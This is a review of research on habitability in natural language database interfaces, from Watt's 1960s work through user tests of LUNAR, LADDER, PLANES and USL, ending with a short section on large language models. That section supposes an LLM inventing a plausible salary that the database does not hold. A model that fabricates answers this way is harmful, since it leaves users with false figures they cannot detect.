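# Learning What an AI Cannot Do: Evidence from Natural Language Interfaces, 1968 to 2026

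## What habitability means and why limits are hard to see

In human-computer interaction, habitability is how well people can say what they need in ordinary language without straying outside the language a system accepts. Every such system has a competence boundary between the tasks it handles correctly and those it does not, and most users have to find it by trial. MASQUE, a research program that answered typed English questions from a database of countries, shows how hard this can be. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) reports that MASQUE could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but could not handle the same question without the second "bordering", "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and Sweden?"

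Someone who has just had an answer to the longer question will assume that the program can handle "and". Androutsopoulos and colleagues call this a false positive expectation, a belief that the system can do something it cannot. If the user had typed the shorter question first, the rejection might have suggested that MASQUE cannot combine two conditions at all. That would be a false negative expectation, a belief that the system cannot do something it can, and the user might never try the wording that works. False negative expectations are probably harder to correct, because a person who has given up on a kind of question stops collecting evidence about it.

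Other ways of using a database mostly avoid this trouble. The manual for a formal query language such as SQL sets out the permitted syntax, and any correctly formed query gets an answer. An on-screen form with boxes for employee, department, phone and manager shows at a glance that the system covers phone numbers but not salaries, which a user could not tell from an empty line for typing English sentences.

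### Why part of English is hard to stay inside

The term "habitability" comes from William Watt, who worked on computer grammars at the US National Bureau of Standards. Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, defined a habitable language as one whose users can say what they want "without straying over the language's boundaries into unallowed sentences". A computer that deals with one subject needs only part of English, but Watt argued that for any subject of interest, the part containing every appropriate sentence is still impossibly large, so the designer has to cut it down without making it uninhabitable.

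Hone and Baber (2001), in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, set out Watt's argument as a scale. A minimally habitable system accepts one wording for each meaning a user might want to express. A fully habitable system accepts every possible paraphrase, and the number of paraphrases grows quickly. If a request has five parts and people can word each part in four ways, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, even with the word order fixed. Real systems fall in between, and their designers have to discover which wordings people will actually use and find a way to tell them which ones the system accepts. George Furnas and colleagues, whose 1987 work Hone and Baber cite, estimated that guessing a single word for each thing would fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

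Learning the permitted part of English is harder than it sounds. Watt explained why in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* in April 1965, three years before the article that defined habitability. In Watt's example, an American archaeologist meets a French colleague who knows a little English. The American tries a simple sentence, sees that the Frenchman understands it, and tries another, reasoning that *x* worked, *y* is like *x*, and so *y* should work too. Eventually the American says a sentence beginning "Whether or not this coincidence was meaningful", which the Frenchman cannot follow, though to the American it was just more English.

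The Frenchman has less trouble staying within the English they share. Each new English sentence is an unfamiliar construction to him, so he knows when he is taking a chance. A programmer writing in ALGOL, a programming language of the time, is in much the same position. A person who types English to a computer is more like the American, because they draw on the whole language when the computer can process only a fragment of it.

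Watt's remedy was to build the most likely guesses into the grammar. A system that accepts "Is a neuron here?" should also accept "Is there a neuron here?" and "Is an astrocyte here?" (an astrocyte is another kind of brain cell). Watt called this property "extrapolative symmetry". The process of adding sentences may never end, because each newly accepted sentence can invite more guesses, and Watt had no evidence either way. Watt also knew of no experiment supporting the claim that people stray more easily in a familiar language, so in 1965 the claim rested on plausibility.

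### Four places where a request can fail

Requests fall outside a system's boundary for different reasons. *Revisiting Habitability in Conversational Systems* (Kocaballi, Coiera and Berkovsky, 2020) summarises a 1997 chapter in which William Ogden and Philip Bernick distinguished four domains of coverage. A small company database with two tables illustrates them. One table lists each employee's department and phone number, and shows that Thompson works in sales and is on 2317. The other lists each department's manager and city, and shows that Ferguson manages the sales department, which is in London.

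| Domain | What it covers | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The things and operations the system can deal with | "What does Thompson earn?" The database holds no salaries. |
| Functional | What a user can express in the system's language | "Who is Thompson's manager?" The system can search only one table per question, so the user must first ask for Thompson's department. |
| Syntactic | The sentence forms available for a given meaning | "In which city is sales?" The system accepts only "Which city is sales in?" |
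| Lexical | The vocabulary | "What is Thompson's extension?" The system's dictionary has "phone" but not "extension". |

The salary question would fail however the user worded it, but the other three requests would succeed if the user changed a word, reordered the sentence or asked in two steps. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe this difference with a simpler pair of terms. Linguistic coverage is the set of wordings and sentence forms a system can interpret. Conceptual coverage is the set of things and operations it can deal with, regardless of wording. It makes sense to rephrase after a linguistic failure and to look elsewhere after a conceptual one.

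When a system rejects a question, the user often cannot tell whether the system lacks the concept or failed to understand the wording, because both failures can produce the same rejection. People therefore keep rephrasing questions about salaries to a system that does not cover salaries, and they give up on questions that the system could have answered if they were worded differently. PLANES, a late-1970s interface to naval aircraft records, did not show its test users when a question was beyond its concepts.

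Some systems did print a reason, such as an unknown word or an over-complex sentence, but this helped only partly. If "extension" and "salary" are both missing from the dictionary, the program can report that each word is unknown. It cannot report that one is a synonym for something in the database and the other is not, because it lacks that information. Long (1994), in *Natural Language as an Interface Style*, relays a related argument from Jean Véronis that even systems with the widest possible coverage reject many sentences, for reasons "too arcane for the user to understand". Véronis saw more promise in a small, regular part of the language, whose limits people could learn through use.

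Wide linguistic coverage can even conceal a conceptual limit. Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural language interfaces to databases*, describe a university database that records which students have registered for which courses. They list several ways of asking which lecturers have more than eight students on a course, including "Who lectures on a course that over eight students go to?" A helpful system would accept this as another paraphrase, but the user who typed it may believe that the database records attendance. The answer would be right about registrations, and nothing on the screen would correct the user's false positive expectation.

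### From grammars to large language models

Early systems translated questions into database queries using a grammar that programmers wrote by hand. The best-known example is LUNAR, which answered questions about the chemistry of moon rocks in the early 1970s. In a simplified version of such a grammar, a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, and short lists give the permitted words of each kind. The program uses these rules to parse "which rock contains magnesium" into a tree. Further rules translate the tree piece by piece. "Which" becomes an instruction to go through every item X, "rock" becomes a test of whether X is a rock, and "contains magnesium" becomes a test of whether X contains magnesium. The finished query prints every X that passes both tests. Later systems usually placed a logical formula between the tree and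 the query, which made them easier to move to a new database. If the dictionary lacked a word or no rule fitted, the translation stopped and the user saw a rejection.

The limits of such a system were thus fixed, and a programmer could in principle work them out from the rules, but the user never saw those rules. Copestake and Sparck Jones regard this concealment as the main attraction of the approach, because a user can ask "Who teaches Smith mathematics?" without knowing that the query must link lecturers to courses and courses to students. But a user who does not need to know how the data is arranged also gets few clues about what data is there. The use of English can also mislead. They argue that the obvious way to think about a system that accepts ordinary sentences is as an "intelligent, rational agent", which no system of the time came close to being. They observe that these interfaces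 had done best in adventure games, where working out which commands the program will accept is part of the fun.

Grammar-based systems could also accept a question and answer it wrongly. "Has every student taken some course?" may mean that each student has taken at least one course, or that there is one course all of them have taken. If two students have taken one course each, but not the same one, the answer is yes on the first reading and no on the second. A program that picks one reading and prints only "no" may have answered a question the user didn't mean to ask. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that looks right. Cruder programs that matched key words without real parsing made stranger mistakes. Androutsopoulos and colleagues mention one that was asked for the titles of employees "in los angeles" and listed the state where each employee worked, because it had matched "in" to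 the postal code for Indiana.

A large language model (LLM) does not reject input outright in this way. It is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It splits the input into short pieces, then repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next piece and adds one, until the reply is complete. It does not check the input against a hand-written grammar, so any input produces text, even if it is misspelled or makes no sense. In its glossary entry on conversational user interfaces, *Human Computer Interaction the Basics* similarly contrasts chat systems that have a controlled vocabulary and grammar with the more open-ended language that LLMs allow.

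In Ogden and Bernick's terms, the lexical and syntactic limits largely disappear, but conceptual limits remain. An LLM can reply that it does not know something, but it produces that reply by the same process as any other, not by checking a list of what it can do. An LLM connected to the company database might correctly answer that the database contains no salaries, or it might invent a plausible figure for Thompson's pay. A user given that figure might not realize that the question had failed, whereas the MASQUE user who asked the shorter question about the Baltic knew that it had.

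### A neglected subject

Interest in habitability has risen and fallen with the use of natural language interfaces. Research on natural language database interfaces peaked in the mid-1980s, and in 1985 Ovum forecast that they should be a standard option for database users by 1987. They were not, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues attribute to problems with the interfaces and to the success of forms and graphics. Hone and Baber report that attention to habitability waned as graphical interfaces took over. On a graphical screen people can act only on what they can see, much as menus that show only legal inputs prevent illegal questions. Habitability became a problem again with speech systems around 2000, then with voice assistants on phones and in homes in the 2010s, and LLM chatbots reached a mass public from late 2022.

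Little research bridged the gap. For their 2020 review, Kocaballi and colleagues searched four publication databases for titles and abstracts that contained "habitability" or "habitable" together with "voice", "speech", "conversation", "dialogue" or "chatbot". Of the 203 papers they found, only 12 had a conversational interface and considered habitability in its design. These 12 date from 1987 to 2017, and only four appeared after 2001. Their definitions of habitability differ. Some concern the match between the user's language and the system's, and others concern predictable behaviour or recovery from errors. The reviewers found only one standardised questionnaire with a habitability scale, on which people rate statements such as "I always knew what to say to the system."

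The figure of 12 understates the existing work. The abstract of Watt's 1968 article contains none of the five companion words, so this search would have missed the paper that defined the term. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that a fuller review should add words such as "discoverability" and "common ground", which other researchers had used in studying much the same problem.

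## User tests of working database interfaces

The people who built natural language interfaces in the 1970s seldom reported how their systems performed with users. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, Tennant (1980) counted 42 papers on language processing at a major artificial intelligence conference in 1977. Only four described any attempt at evaluation beyond examples of correctly analysed language. Papers commonly described a program and listed about 20 sentences it could handle. Readers could learn from such a list that certain sentences were inside the competence boundary, but not how easily a user could stay within it.

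A few tests had real users try working systems. Most of the headline success rates were between 65 and 90 per cent, but they depended heavily on who the users were, what they already knew and which questions the testers excluded.

### LUNAR and LADDER

LUNAR, the moon-rock program, had an early trial at a Lunar Science Conference, where its developers invited geologists to ask it questions. The trial produced 111 requests, and LUNAR handled 78 per cent of them satisfactorily. Another 12 per cent failed because of small clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, which the developers corrected during the demonstration or soon afterwards. The remaining 10 per cent failed because LUNAR could not parse or interpret them.

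Tennant points out that this trial left much untested. The organisers removed questions that made comparisons or went beyond the database. Many geologists asked their questions before anyone could tell them what the database contained, so they probably asked for a good deal that it lacked, but the failures don't include those requests. A typist entered the remaining questions, so the trial did not test LUNAR on the geologists' own spelling, punctuation and abbreviations. One request on record contains "K / RB RATIOS", and nobody can tell whether "potassium rubidium ratios" would have worked. The 78 per cent figure therefore measures linguistic coverage for requests already within the system's conceptual coverage.

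LADDER answered questions about ships from a naval database. In its test, people typed their queries themselves, but only after thorough preparation. Miller, Hershman and Kelly, who published the test in 1978, gave 13 people a packet describing the database several days before the session and 90 minutes of training just before it. Users heard a tutorial on LADDER's grammar, copied out five queries for practice, and then composed 39 queries on paper. A LADDER expert criticised their attempts and showed them five acceptable wordings for each. The testers then set 15 problems, which an expert could have solved with 18 queries.

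They lost one person's data and discarded the data of two others because they had made little or no progress, which Tennant considered an insufficient reason. Those two may have been the most informative cases for judging whether people can learn a system's limits.

LADDER's treatment of questions about distance shows why its users needed the training. It accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu" (PECOS is a ship) but rejected "What is distance between PECOS and Honolulu", because it required "the" before "distance", though not before "PECOS". It also accepted "How far is PECOS from here". It rejected "What is the distance between Honolulu and PECOS", which differs from the first question only in the order of the names.

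The testers conceded that LADDER would certainly have looked severely limited if users had not been trained. Tennant replied that people gain little from an English interface if they must first learn which structures it accepts and how the database is arranged. Because the users had been trained, the test measured how well people could learn LADDER's version of English and did not show how they would have managed with their own.

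### A guessing exercise

PLANES, the interface to the US Navy's flight and maintenance records, scanned each question from left to right for phrases that it could turn into parts of a database query, and largely ignored the grammar of the whole sentence. In "How many A7's flew three or more catapult flights in May, 1971?" it would find a question word, a type of aircraft (the A7 is an attack plane), an action, a condition on flights and a time period. It then checked whether these pieces made up a complete query. If one was missing, it took that piece from the user's previous question.

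Tennant used PLANES to show how little a list of successes reveals. The sentences he used appear below in a different order, and the reader has to guess which ones PLANES interpreted correctly. A plane's NOR ("not operationally ready") hours are the time it was out of service, and "it" in the third sentence refers to plane 3.

1. What planes do you know about
2. How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73
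3. Give me the hours of NOR that it had in June '73
4. How many flights did plane 3 perform in May
5. How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970
6. What types of aircraft are there
7. Now I want to talk about A7's
8. Give me the NOR hours for plane 3 for March 2 and 3, 1973
9. Give me the NOR hours and number of flights for planes 2,3,4
10. Let my favorite plane mean plane 7
11. How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR

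Tennant refers to twelve sentences but lists only eleven, because the numbering skips one. PLANES interpreted sentences 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 correctly and failed on the other six.

Some of the reasons are trivial. Number 6 worked because the programmers had stored a ready-made reply to it. They could have done the same for number 1 but didn't. Number 3 failed because they had forgotten to include the phrase "hours of NOR", which they could easily have added.

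Other failures came from the basic design. PLANES could recognise a phrase only if its words were adjacent, so in number 11 it could not connect "hours" with "of NOR" and took "hours" to mean flight hours. It treated almost everything a user typed as a database query, so it could not handle number 7. It gave "perform" its most common meaning in these records, a maintenance action, which was right for number 5 but wrong for number 4. It could represent a list of planes, as in number 9, or a span of time, as in number 5, but not the list of dates in number 8.

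The exercise does not measure how often users would meet such failures, because Tennant chose the sentences to make a point. But the five successes came from a published description of PLANES, and a reader of that description could hardly have predicted the six failures. There is similar evidence for SHRDLU, a celebrated program of the early 1970s whose developer, Terry Winograd, had illustrated it with a long and impressive dialogue. Another researcher, Stanley Petrick, recombined the constructions in that dialogue into new sentences without adding any words or concepts. Winograd thought that SHRDLU could process only a few of them.

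### The PLANES test

Tennant's main test used 14 students from the university's Aviation Institute who were a few weeks from qualifying in aircraft maintenance. All were pilots, averaging 218 flying hours. They knew the subject well but knew PLANES only from a short written description of the kind of data it held. Each student received the same seven problems in random order. Tennant presented the problems as empty tables and graphs, so the students had to work out from the labels what to ask for and could not copy the wording.

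The problems in the main test suited PLANES. In earlier trials, people familiar with aviation had proposed problems they considered realistic, but these led users to ask about things the database did not cover, such as pilots. Another early problem called for data on two consecutive days. Users typed "on May 16 and 17", which PLANES could not represent, and tried many variations before finding "from May 16 to 17", which it could. Tennant left such problems out of the main test because users would have spent too much of their session on that one limitation.

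An expert could have solved the seven problems with eight questions. On average, the students asked about 28 questions and answered five problems, in sessions of an hour and a half to two hours. Four students answered all seven, but Tennant reports that one problem went unsolved, so some of their answers must have been incomplete or wrong.

The students typed 429 utterances. Tennant set aside 27 that had run into software bugs unrelated to language. Of the other 402, PLANES processed 68.4 per cent properly and 29.1 per cent improperly, and it could not interpret 2.5 per cent. Individual success rates were spread fairly evenly from 39.1 to 89.4 per cent.

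Tennant also counted the kinds of error that each student caused and no earlier student had. The counts were too scattered to show a trend. If they had declined, designers could have hoped to fix a system by watching a small group of users, but Tennant expected new users to keep bringing their own quirks. One user of Tennant's earlier program, which answered questions about university courses, kept typing "deal with" even though the program repeatedly asked for a paraphrase.

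### Why the success rate did not track problems solved

Tennant compared each student's success rate with the points they earned on the problems and found that students with higher rates did not tend to earn more points. Many of the students whose questions PLANES processed most reliably made relatively little progress.

One problem explains much of this. Students had to find plane 4's NOR hours in each month of 1973. One student typed "How many NOR hours did plane 4 have in Jan of 1973" and then repeated the question for each of the other eleven months, which counted as twelve successes. Another typed "List the NOR hours in each month of 1973 for plane 4" and got everything at once, which counted as one success.

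Others tried to avoid the repetition but found no wording that worked. They asked for the hours "in the consecutive months of 1973", or listed the months and added "separately". PLANES ignored the word "each" and normally answered a "how many" question with a count or a total. "How many NOR hours did plane 4 have for each month in 1973?" therefore failed, although it looks like a paraphrase of the request that began with "List".

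All but one of the students who attempted this problem eventually solved it. Those who needed only one or two questions had overall success rates about 20 per cent lower than those who went month by month. The success rate counts every utterance equally, however much information it asks for. A person who finds the right wording on the eighth attempt scores one out of eight, and a person who types twelve monthly questions scores twelve out of twelve, though both complete the same table. A success rate can therefore rise because users stop asking difficult questions.

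### Whether users learned the limits

Tennant concluded that tests of this kind cannot reveal what people would like a system to do, because users "adapt too quickly to the limitations of the system". A later account of the same test, which Tennant wrote with Thompson, Ross and one other colleague, appears to contradict this. *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, the 1983 paper that introduced the menu-based system NLMENU, reports that the users "did not successfully adapt" because they had no clear way to learn the limits.

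Both statements can be true if users quickly changed how they typed but did so based on a wrong idea of what the system could handle. The monthly questions fit this reading. Because PLANES could fill in missing parts from the previous question, a student who had asked about January needed only to type "Feb" and then "Mar". None of them did, and those who went month by month retyped the whole sentence each time. Some PLANES users also avoided pronouns, conjunctions and shortened questions, which meant considerably more typing. When Tennant asked why, they often replied that they had assumed the system could not handle them. Users had the same kind of false negative expectation about complex queries. According to Thompson and colleagues, because about a third of even simple queries failed, users did not go on to more complex ones, many of which PLANES could have processed.

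However, they may not have come from experience with PLANES. In 1975 Malhotra ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer. Some participants held back in the same way, even though the supposed program understood them very well. People may have arrived with a low opinion of computers and never tested it.

Retyping could also have been sensible for someone who was merely unsure whether a shorter sentence would work. PLANES took 68 seconds to respond on average, so 28 questions meant about half an hour of waiting. A sentence that had just worked was likely to work again, and trying a shorter one might have wasted another minute.

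Other students made the opposite mistake, typing words such as "separately" or "consecutive months" that assumed PLANES had abilities it lacked. The published success rates cover whole sessions, so they do not show whether anyone failed less often towards the end. At most, the evidence suggests that many users settled on a few safe wordings well within the system's limits, while others kept exceeding those limits, and that neither group learned where they were.

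The two accounts also differ on what the students knew at the start. Thompson and colleagues say that a training session had explained what the system could and could not do. According to the thesis, the students received only the written description of the data and no instruction in using PLANES. The thesis describes the procedure in much more detail and is probably right. If so, the students' failure to learn the system's limits is less surprising, because nobody had explained them.

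A second group of students knew that their questions went through a terminal to a person, which gave them an easier way to find out what was possible. They worked on a harder, open-ended problem, which was to explain why planes had spent 25 per cent more hours out of service in 1971 than in other years. Several asked what was possible before they asked for the data, with phrases such as "Is there any way that I could get some form of summary". The transcripts from PLANES itself contain no questions about its capabilities. The difference may be due partly to the task, because the second group had already been told that several requests were impossible or would take a long time. Still, people evidently know how to ask about another party's limits when they expect a useful reply.

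### Wrong answers and the paraphrase

PLANES misprocessed about 117 utterances and failed to interpret only about 10, because its designers had built it to make some sense of whatever the user typed. Wrong answers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the points that students lost on the problems, even though this design seems likely to cause errors that users don't notice. Students lost most of the points because they ran out of time or tried and failed to get data, and in those cases they knew that they had failed.

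One likely reason is that PLANES translated each query back into English and required the user to approve this paraphrase before it ran the query. A student who had asked for time out of service and saw a paraphrase about flight hours could stop there. Tennant does not report how many errors the students caught this way, so the paraphrase's contribution is a guess.

Students could also check replies against the problems they were solving. A student who had twelve boxes to fill and received one number would know that something had gone wrong. Some replies were too odd to deceive anyone. When a student asked for the time taken by flights between two dates in June 1973, a bug made PLANES reply with the time of day.

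The paraphrase was an imperfect guide to what PLANES could do. PLANES generated it from the formal query, so it followed the structure of the database, which the students had not learned. PLANES also could not process its own paraphrases, and would have misunderstood a user who copied their wording. A paraphrase could therefore help people catch an error, but it did not show them how to word the next question. Thompson and colleagues observe, in discussing another system, RENDEZVOUS, that people have some trouble comparing a restatement with what they typed.

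A paraphrase also could not protect users from an answer that was correct but misleading. In an early trial, someone asked how many flight hours planes 1 and 2 had in June, and PLANES replied "27". Plane 1 had flown all 27 hours and plane 2 none. Tennant's earlier program about university courses returned a single course when asked how many "deal with computers", because only one listed that word among its topics. Another 15 or 20 covered subjects such as computer graphics and computer architecture. A user who did not already know the courses would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

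### Figures from longer use

For systems in longer use, researchers reported success rates close to or higher than that of PLANES. Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues (1983) collected several of these rates in *Natural Language for Database Queries*. Fred Damerau recorded a year of queries to TQA, a system used in a city planning department, and 513 of 788 (65 per cent) succeeded. Larry Harris reported 80 to 90 per cent for ROBOT, which later became the commercial product Intellect. In two studies of the German version of USL (User Specialty Languages), a prototype that translated ordinary questions into SQL, more than 80 per cent of queries succeeded.

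These figures are hard to compare with one another or with Tennant's. Damerau does not report how the users trained, what help they had or how the queries were scored. One study of USL used 2,200 utterances from a single expert user. People who use a system for months have time to settle on wordings that work, and those who struggle with it may stop submitting queries. A system can therefore have a high success rate in long-term use even if newcomers find its limits very hard to learn.

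How failures are scored matters just as much. Some of the students' utterances to PLANES were unclear even to a human reader, and Tennant counted these against the program on the grounds that it should have been able to report that it had not understood. Vassiliou and colleagues mention that only 40 of the 117 errors were due to inadequacies of PLANES. If only those 40 and the 10 uninterpreted utterances counted as failures, the success rate would rise from 68 to about 88 per cent, within the range Harris reported for ROBOT.

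### The New York University field study

The most careful comparison under working conditions took place at New York University's business school. In *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983) compared SQL with the English version of USL, which they call NLS. The database held records of the school's alumni and their donations. Deans and fundraisers had real questions about it but no time to take part in research, so the team paid eight people aged 22 to 30, all with a little computing experience, to find the answers.

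Four of the eight started with USL and four with SQL, and they switched after about six weeks. They trained in each language before using it, and the USL training covered its restrictions and ways around them. Even a simple request could require peculiar English. To list Californian alumni whose surname began with S, the user had to ask for those "whose last name is like S%".

The eight worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries, with the following results.

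| Measure | USL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an essentially correct solution | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| Tasks at least partly solved | 51.2% | 67.9% |
| Queries that returned essentially correct output | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| Queries essentially correct under laboratory grading | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| Queries at least correctable under laboratory grading | 75.5% | 57.0% |

The last three rows describe the same queries, judged by different criteria. USL's success rate is 4, 22 or 76 per cent depending on the criterion, and it exceeds SQL's under the most generous one. That criterion gives credit for queries that a good system should have been able to correct, even though they left the user without an answer. In both languages, a smaller share of queries was essentially correct than in the team's pencil-and-paper experiments, where the two languages' scores were also much closer. Jarke and colleagues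 attribute the poorer field results to the greater complexity of real work and to optimistic grading in laboratories.

USL was at a disadvantage in the first phase because its developers did not fix some of its bugs until the phase was almost over. Users solved 4.8 per cent of tasks with USL and 39.1 per cent with SQL in that phase, and 30 and 50 per cent in the second. Noisy telephone lines hampered both languages, but SQL stayed well ahead when the team excluded the affected queries. USL also had fewer functions, but SQL still led by 52.4 to 23.6 per cent on the tasks that each language could fully answer.

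USL's 17.1 per cent amounts to only about seven solved tasks, and one person solved more than half of them. Five of the eight people solved none. Jarke and colleagues concluded that a person either understands how to use the system or does not, with "little middle ground".

The one clear advantage of English was shorter queries. The average USL query contained about 11 words and symbols, and the average SQL query 34. But people needed about 16 queries per task with USL and 10 with SQL, and the total time was slightly longer with USL.

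All eight said they preferred SQL. They found it predictable, whereas a slight rewording of a successful USL query might fail. When the team later let five of them choose a language for each new task, they picked SQL 26 times out of 30, even for kinds of task that had gone better in USL. They had all learned SQL and practised it for weeks, so their preference is weak evidence about people who would never learn a formal language. It does show that, for people who know both, being able to learn what the system accepts may matter more than being free to type English.

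How users handled errors points to the same difference. After a failed query, SQL users were about two and a half times as likely as USL users to try the same query again, looking for the mistake, while USL users were almost twice as likely to start again with new wording. USL users had little choice, because the system gave almost no constructive feedback and they usually could not tell which part of the sentence had caused the error. Users reported being unable to work out how to do the task in about half of USL sessions, compared with a fifth of SQL sessions.

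In *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID*, Templeton and Burger explain why better messages were difficult to provide. Their interface, EUFID, could help users correct a misspelt word. But if it recognised every word and could not connect the words' meanings, there was often no single point at which the analysis had gone wrong. Templeton and Burger wanted it to answer "What companies does Mohawk ship to?" by explaining that Mohawk was not a company in the database and listing those that were. This would have required EUFID to interpret the part of the question it had analysed, but they write that it "either succeeds or fails completely".

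## Experiments on training users and shaping their language

The students who tried PLANES had almost no instruction, so their difficulties do not show whether training would have helped. Controlled experiments can test this because researchers decide who is trained and then give everyone the same tasks. In most of these experiments, participants wrote their questions on paper or a hidden person processed them, so bugs and slow computers did not distort the results.

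### The USL laboratory study

Alongside its field study, the New York University team ran a laboratory experiment on the same two languages, SQL and USL. Vassiliou and colleagues paid 61 students with little or no computing experience and assigned them at random to three groups. All of them spent two hours learning about the application, the database of alumni and donations. Then 34 students trained in USL for three and a half hours, and 17 trained in SQL for the same amount of time. The other ten were to use USL without language training. They had a ten-minute introduction explaining that USL was a question-answering system.

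Everyone then took the same written test. Each of its 15 problems described a situation at the alumni office, and the students had to write queries that would produce the answer. The details were scattered through each description so that students using English could not just copy it out. Two examiners graded the results and counted a query as essentially correct if it was right or contained only a minor error, such as "Bston" for Boston.

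| Group | People | Language training | Essentially correct queries | Mean score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL, untrained | 10 | 10 minutes | 4.7% | 2.83 |
| USL, trained | 34 | 3.5 hours | 44.6% | 6.89 |
| SQL | 17 | 3.5 hours | 53.3% | 7.14 |

The trained USL group and the SQL group did not differ significantly. English saved some effort, since USL answers averaged 21 words and SQL answers 34, and the SQL group took longer. But the USL group needed hours of training in how to use their own language before they did about as well as SQL beginners.

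The untrained students mostly failed by writing procedures. One of them, looking for large donors in 1981, told the system to get identification numbers from the donations table, match them with the alumni or companies in other tables, and list names and addresses. A clerk could have followed these instructions, but USL was designed to take a question about the result and leave the searching to the database software. The two hours on the application may have encouraged the mistake, because this student evidently knew that the data was stored in tables.

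The USL training mostly covered what the system could not do. A beginner in SQL knows none of the language, so the teacher can explain the syntax and then work through examples. USL's users could already write English but did not know which parts of it USL would reject, much like the American archaeologist in Watt's example. The trainers therefore explained that USL had no intelligence, named the main constructions it did not support (sentence fragments, for instance), and gave examples of ways around the restrictions.

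The trained students tried to follow these restrictions, which made their English worse. To find out where John Eastburn lived, they would ask about the alumnus "whose first is john and whose last name is eastburn". The examiners gave the students' answers an average of 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness and 3.1 for grammar. The students could not find out whether a plainer question would have worked, because they got no response to what they wrote.

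The figure for untrained users comes from only ten people. They were given 150 problems in total and got about seven essentially right, so one person could have produced all the successes. The trained students had spent hours looking at example queries, so some of their advantage probably came from learning what a query is rather than from learning USL's limits. Testing another group that studied the same examples without being told about the restrictions would have separated the two effects.

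The untrained students might have done better with feedback from a terminal. A working system would have rejected the first procedure, and some of them might then have tried a question. Vassiliou and colleagues accept that constructive feedback could raise performance above what they measured, although they otherwise expected real conditions to lower it. They also mention Egly and Loebner's analysis of four sessions with REL, another English interface, in which users worked out from their knowledge of English which constructions the system permitted.

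Without feedback, the students rated how certain they were of their approach to each problem, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their scores (r = 0.33). Average certainty did not differ significantly between the conditions. Vassiliou and colleagues do not specify whether this comparison included the ten untrained participants. If it did, people who got fewer than one query in twenty right were not noticeably less certain than people who got about half right.

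### Questions the database could not answer

The USL test gave participants problems that the database could solve, so it measured how well they handled linguistic coverage. An earlier experiment came closer to testing conceptual coverage, because participants had to think of the questions themselves. In *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978), Shneiderman argued that knowing English does not tell people what a database contains or what kinds of question it can answer. A manager might ask a database, "How can I improve profits?" In Shneiderman's view, someone who learns a formal query language also learns what it makes sense to ask.

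Small and Weldon had already compared English with SEQUEL, the forerunner of SQL, and found that people were faster in SEQUEL and no less accurate. But their participants worked from answers marked on sample tables, so they only had to word a question, not decide what to ask. Shneiderman instead asked 22 students on a programming course to imagine choosing a store department to work in, and to write down every question that might help them decide.

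Each student did this exercise twice, once in English and once in a simplified SEQUEL, with 15 minutes for each. Eleven started with English and eleven with SEQUEL. For SEQUEL training, the students studied a four-page booklet for 15 minutes and took a short comprehension test. Shneiderman counted a question as valid if the database could answer it and it was relevant to the choice of department.

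The students asked about as many valid questions in English as in SEQUEL (an average of 2.5 against 3.0), but far more invalid ones in English (1.91 against 0.23). Twelve of the 22 students asked at least one invalid question in English, and only three did in SEQUEL. Typical invalid questions were "What is the personality of the managers?" and whether people liked working in the department. The English instructions had listed the available data (employees' names, salaries, managers, departments, ages and years of employment), but the list was evidently not enough to keep the students within it.

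As expected, SEQUEL users asked fewer impossible questions, since a SEQUEL query has to name a column of the table and there was no column for personality. The order of the exercises is more informative. Of the eleven students who began with English, nine asked invalid questions in that exercise, and the group averaged 2.9 per student. Of the eleven who did the SEQUEL exercise first, only three asked invalid questions in English, and the group averaged 0.9. SEQUEL's grammar no longer restricted these students, but Shneiderman suggested that they had learned a way of structuring questions from it and carried it over to English.

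This is some evidence that people can learn conceptual coverage quickly, but it is less clear what taught them. The SEQUEL materials included an example table, and students had to work out the answers to queries from it in the comprehension test. Those who began with English had seen only the list of topics. Students may have learned from working with the data rather than from the query language. The English instructions also didn't mention a computer or a database, and a question about the managers' personalities is sensible for a person choosing a job. Shneiderman mainly meant the experiment to demonstrate a method, and wanted others to replicate it before anyone drew recommendations from it.

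### The vocabulary problem

People who know what a system can do may still fail to ask for it in words the system accepts. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

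An invented example shows what this means for someone guessing commands. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would call the command for removing a file "delete", 20 per cent would call it "remove", and "erase", "cancel", "drop", "cut" and "omit" would each be the choice of 10 per cent. The probability that two people picked at random agree is

0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.18.

A designer who names the command with their own favourite word is in the position of one of those two people, so the name will match a newcomer's first guess 18 per cent of the time and fail the other 82 per cent. Furnas and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that a single word fails 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

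The designer could do better by asking a sample of users and choosing "delete", which would match 30 per cent of first guesses. But if the probability of agreement is below 0.20, any single word would fail to match more than half of first guesses. That probability is the sum of the squares of all the words' shares, so it is at least the square of the largest share. The most popular word must therefore have a share below √0.20, or about 45 per cent.

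A rejected word therefore also reveals little about what the system can do. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the program can or cannot remove files, and types "remove". If the program cannot do it, rejection is certain. If it can, but its designer chose a personal favourite as the command name, the probability of rejection is still 80 per cent. After the rejection, the user should put the chance that the program can remove files at 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent, slightly lower than before. If "delete" and "erase" fail as well, the chance is still 0.4/1.4, or 29 per cent. A user who gives up after the first attempt has formed a false negative expectation on very weak evidence.

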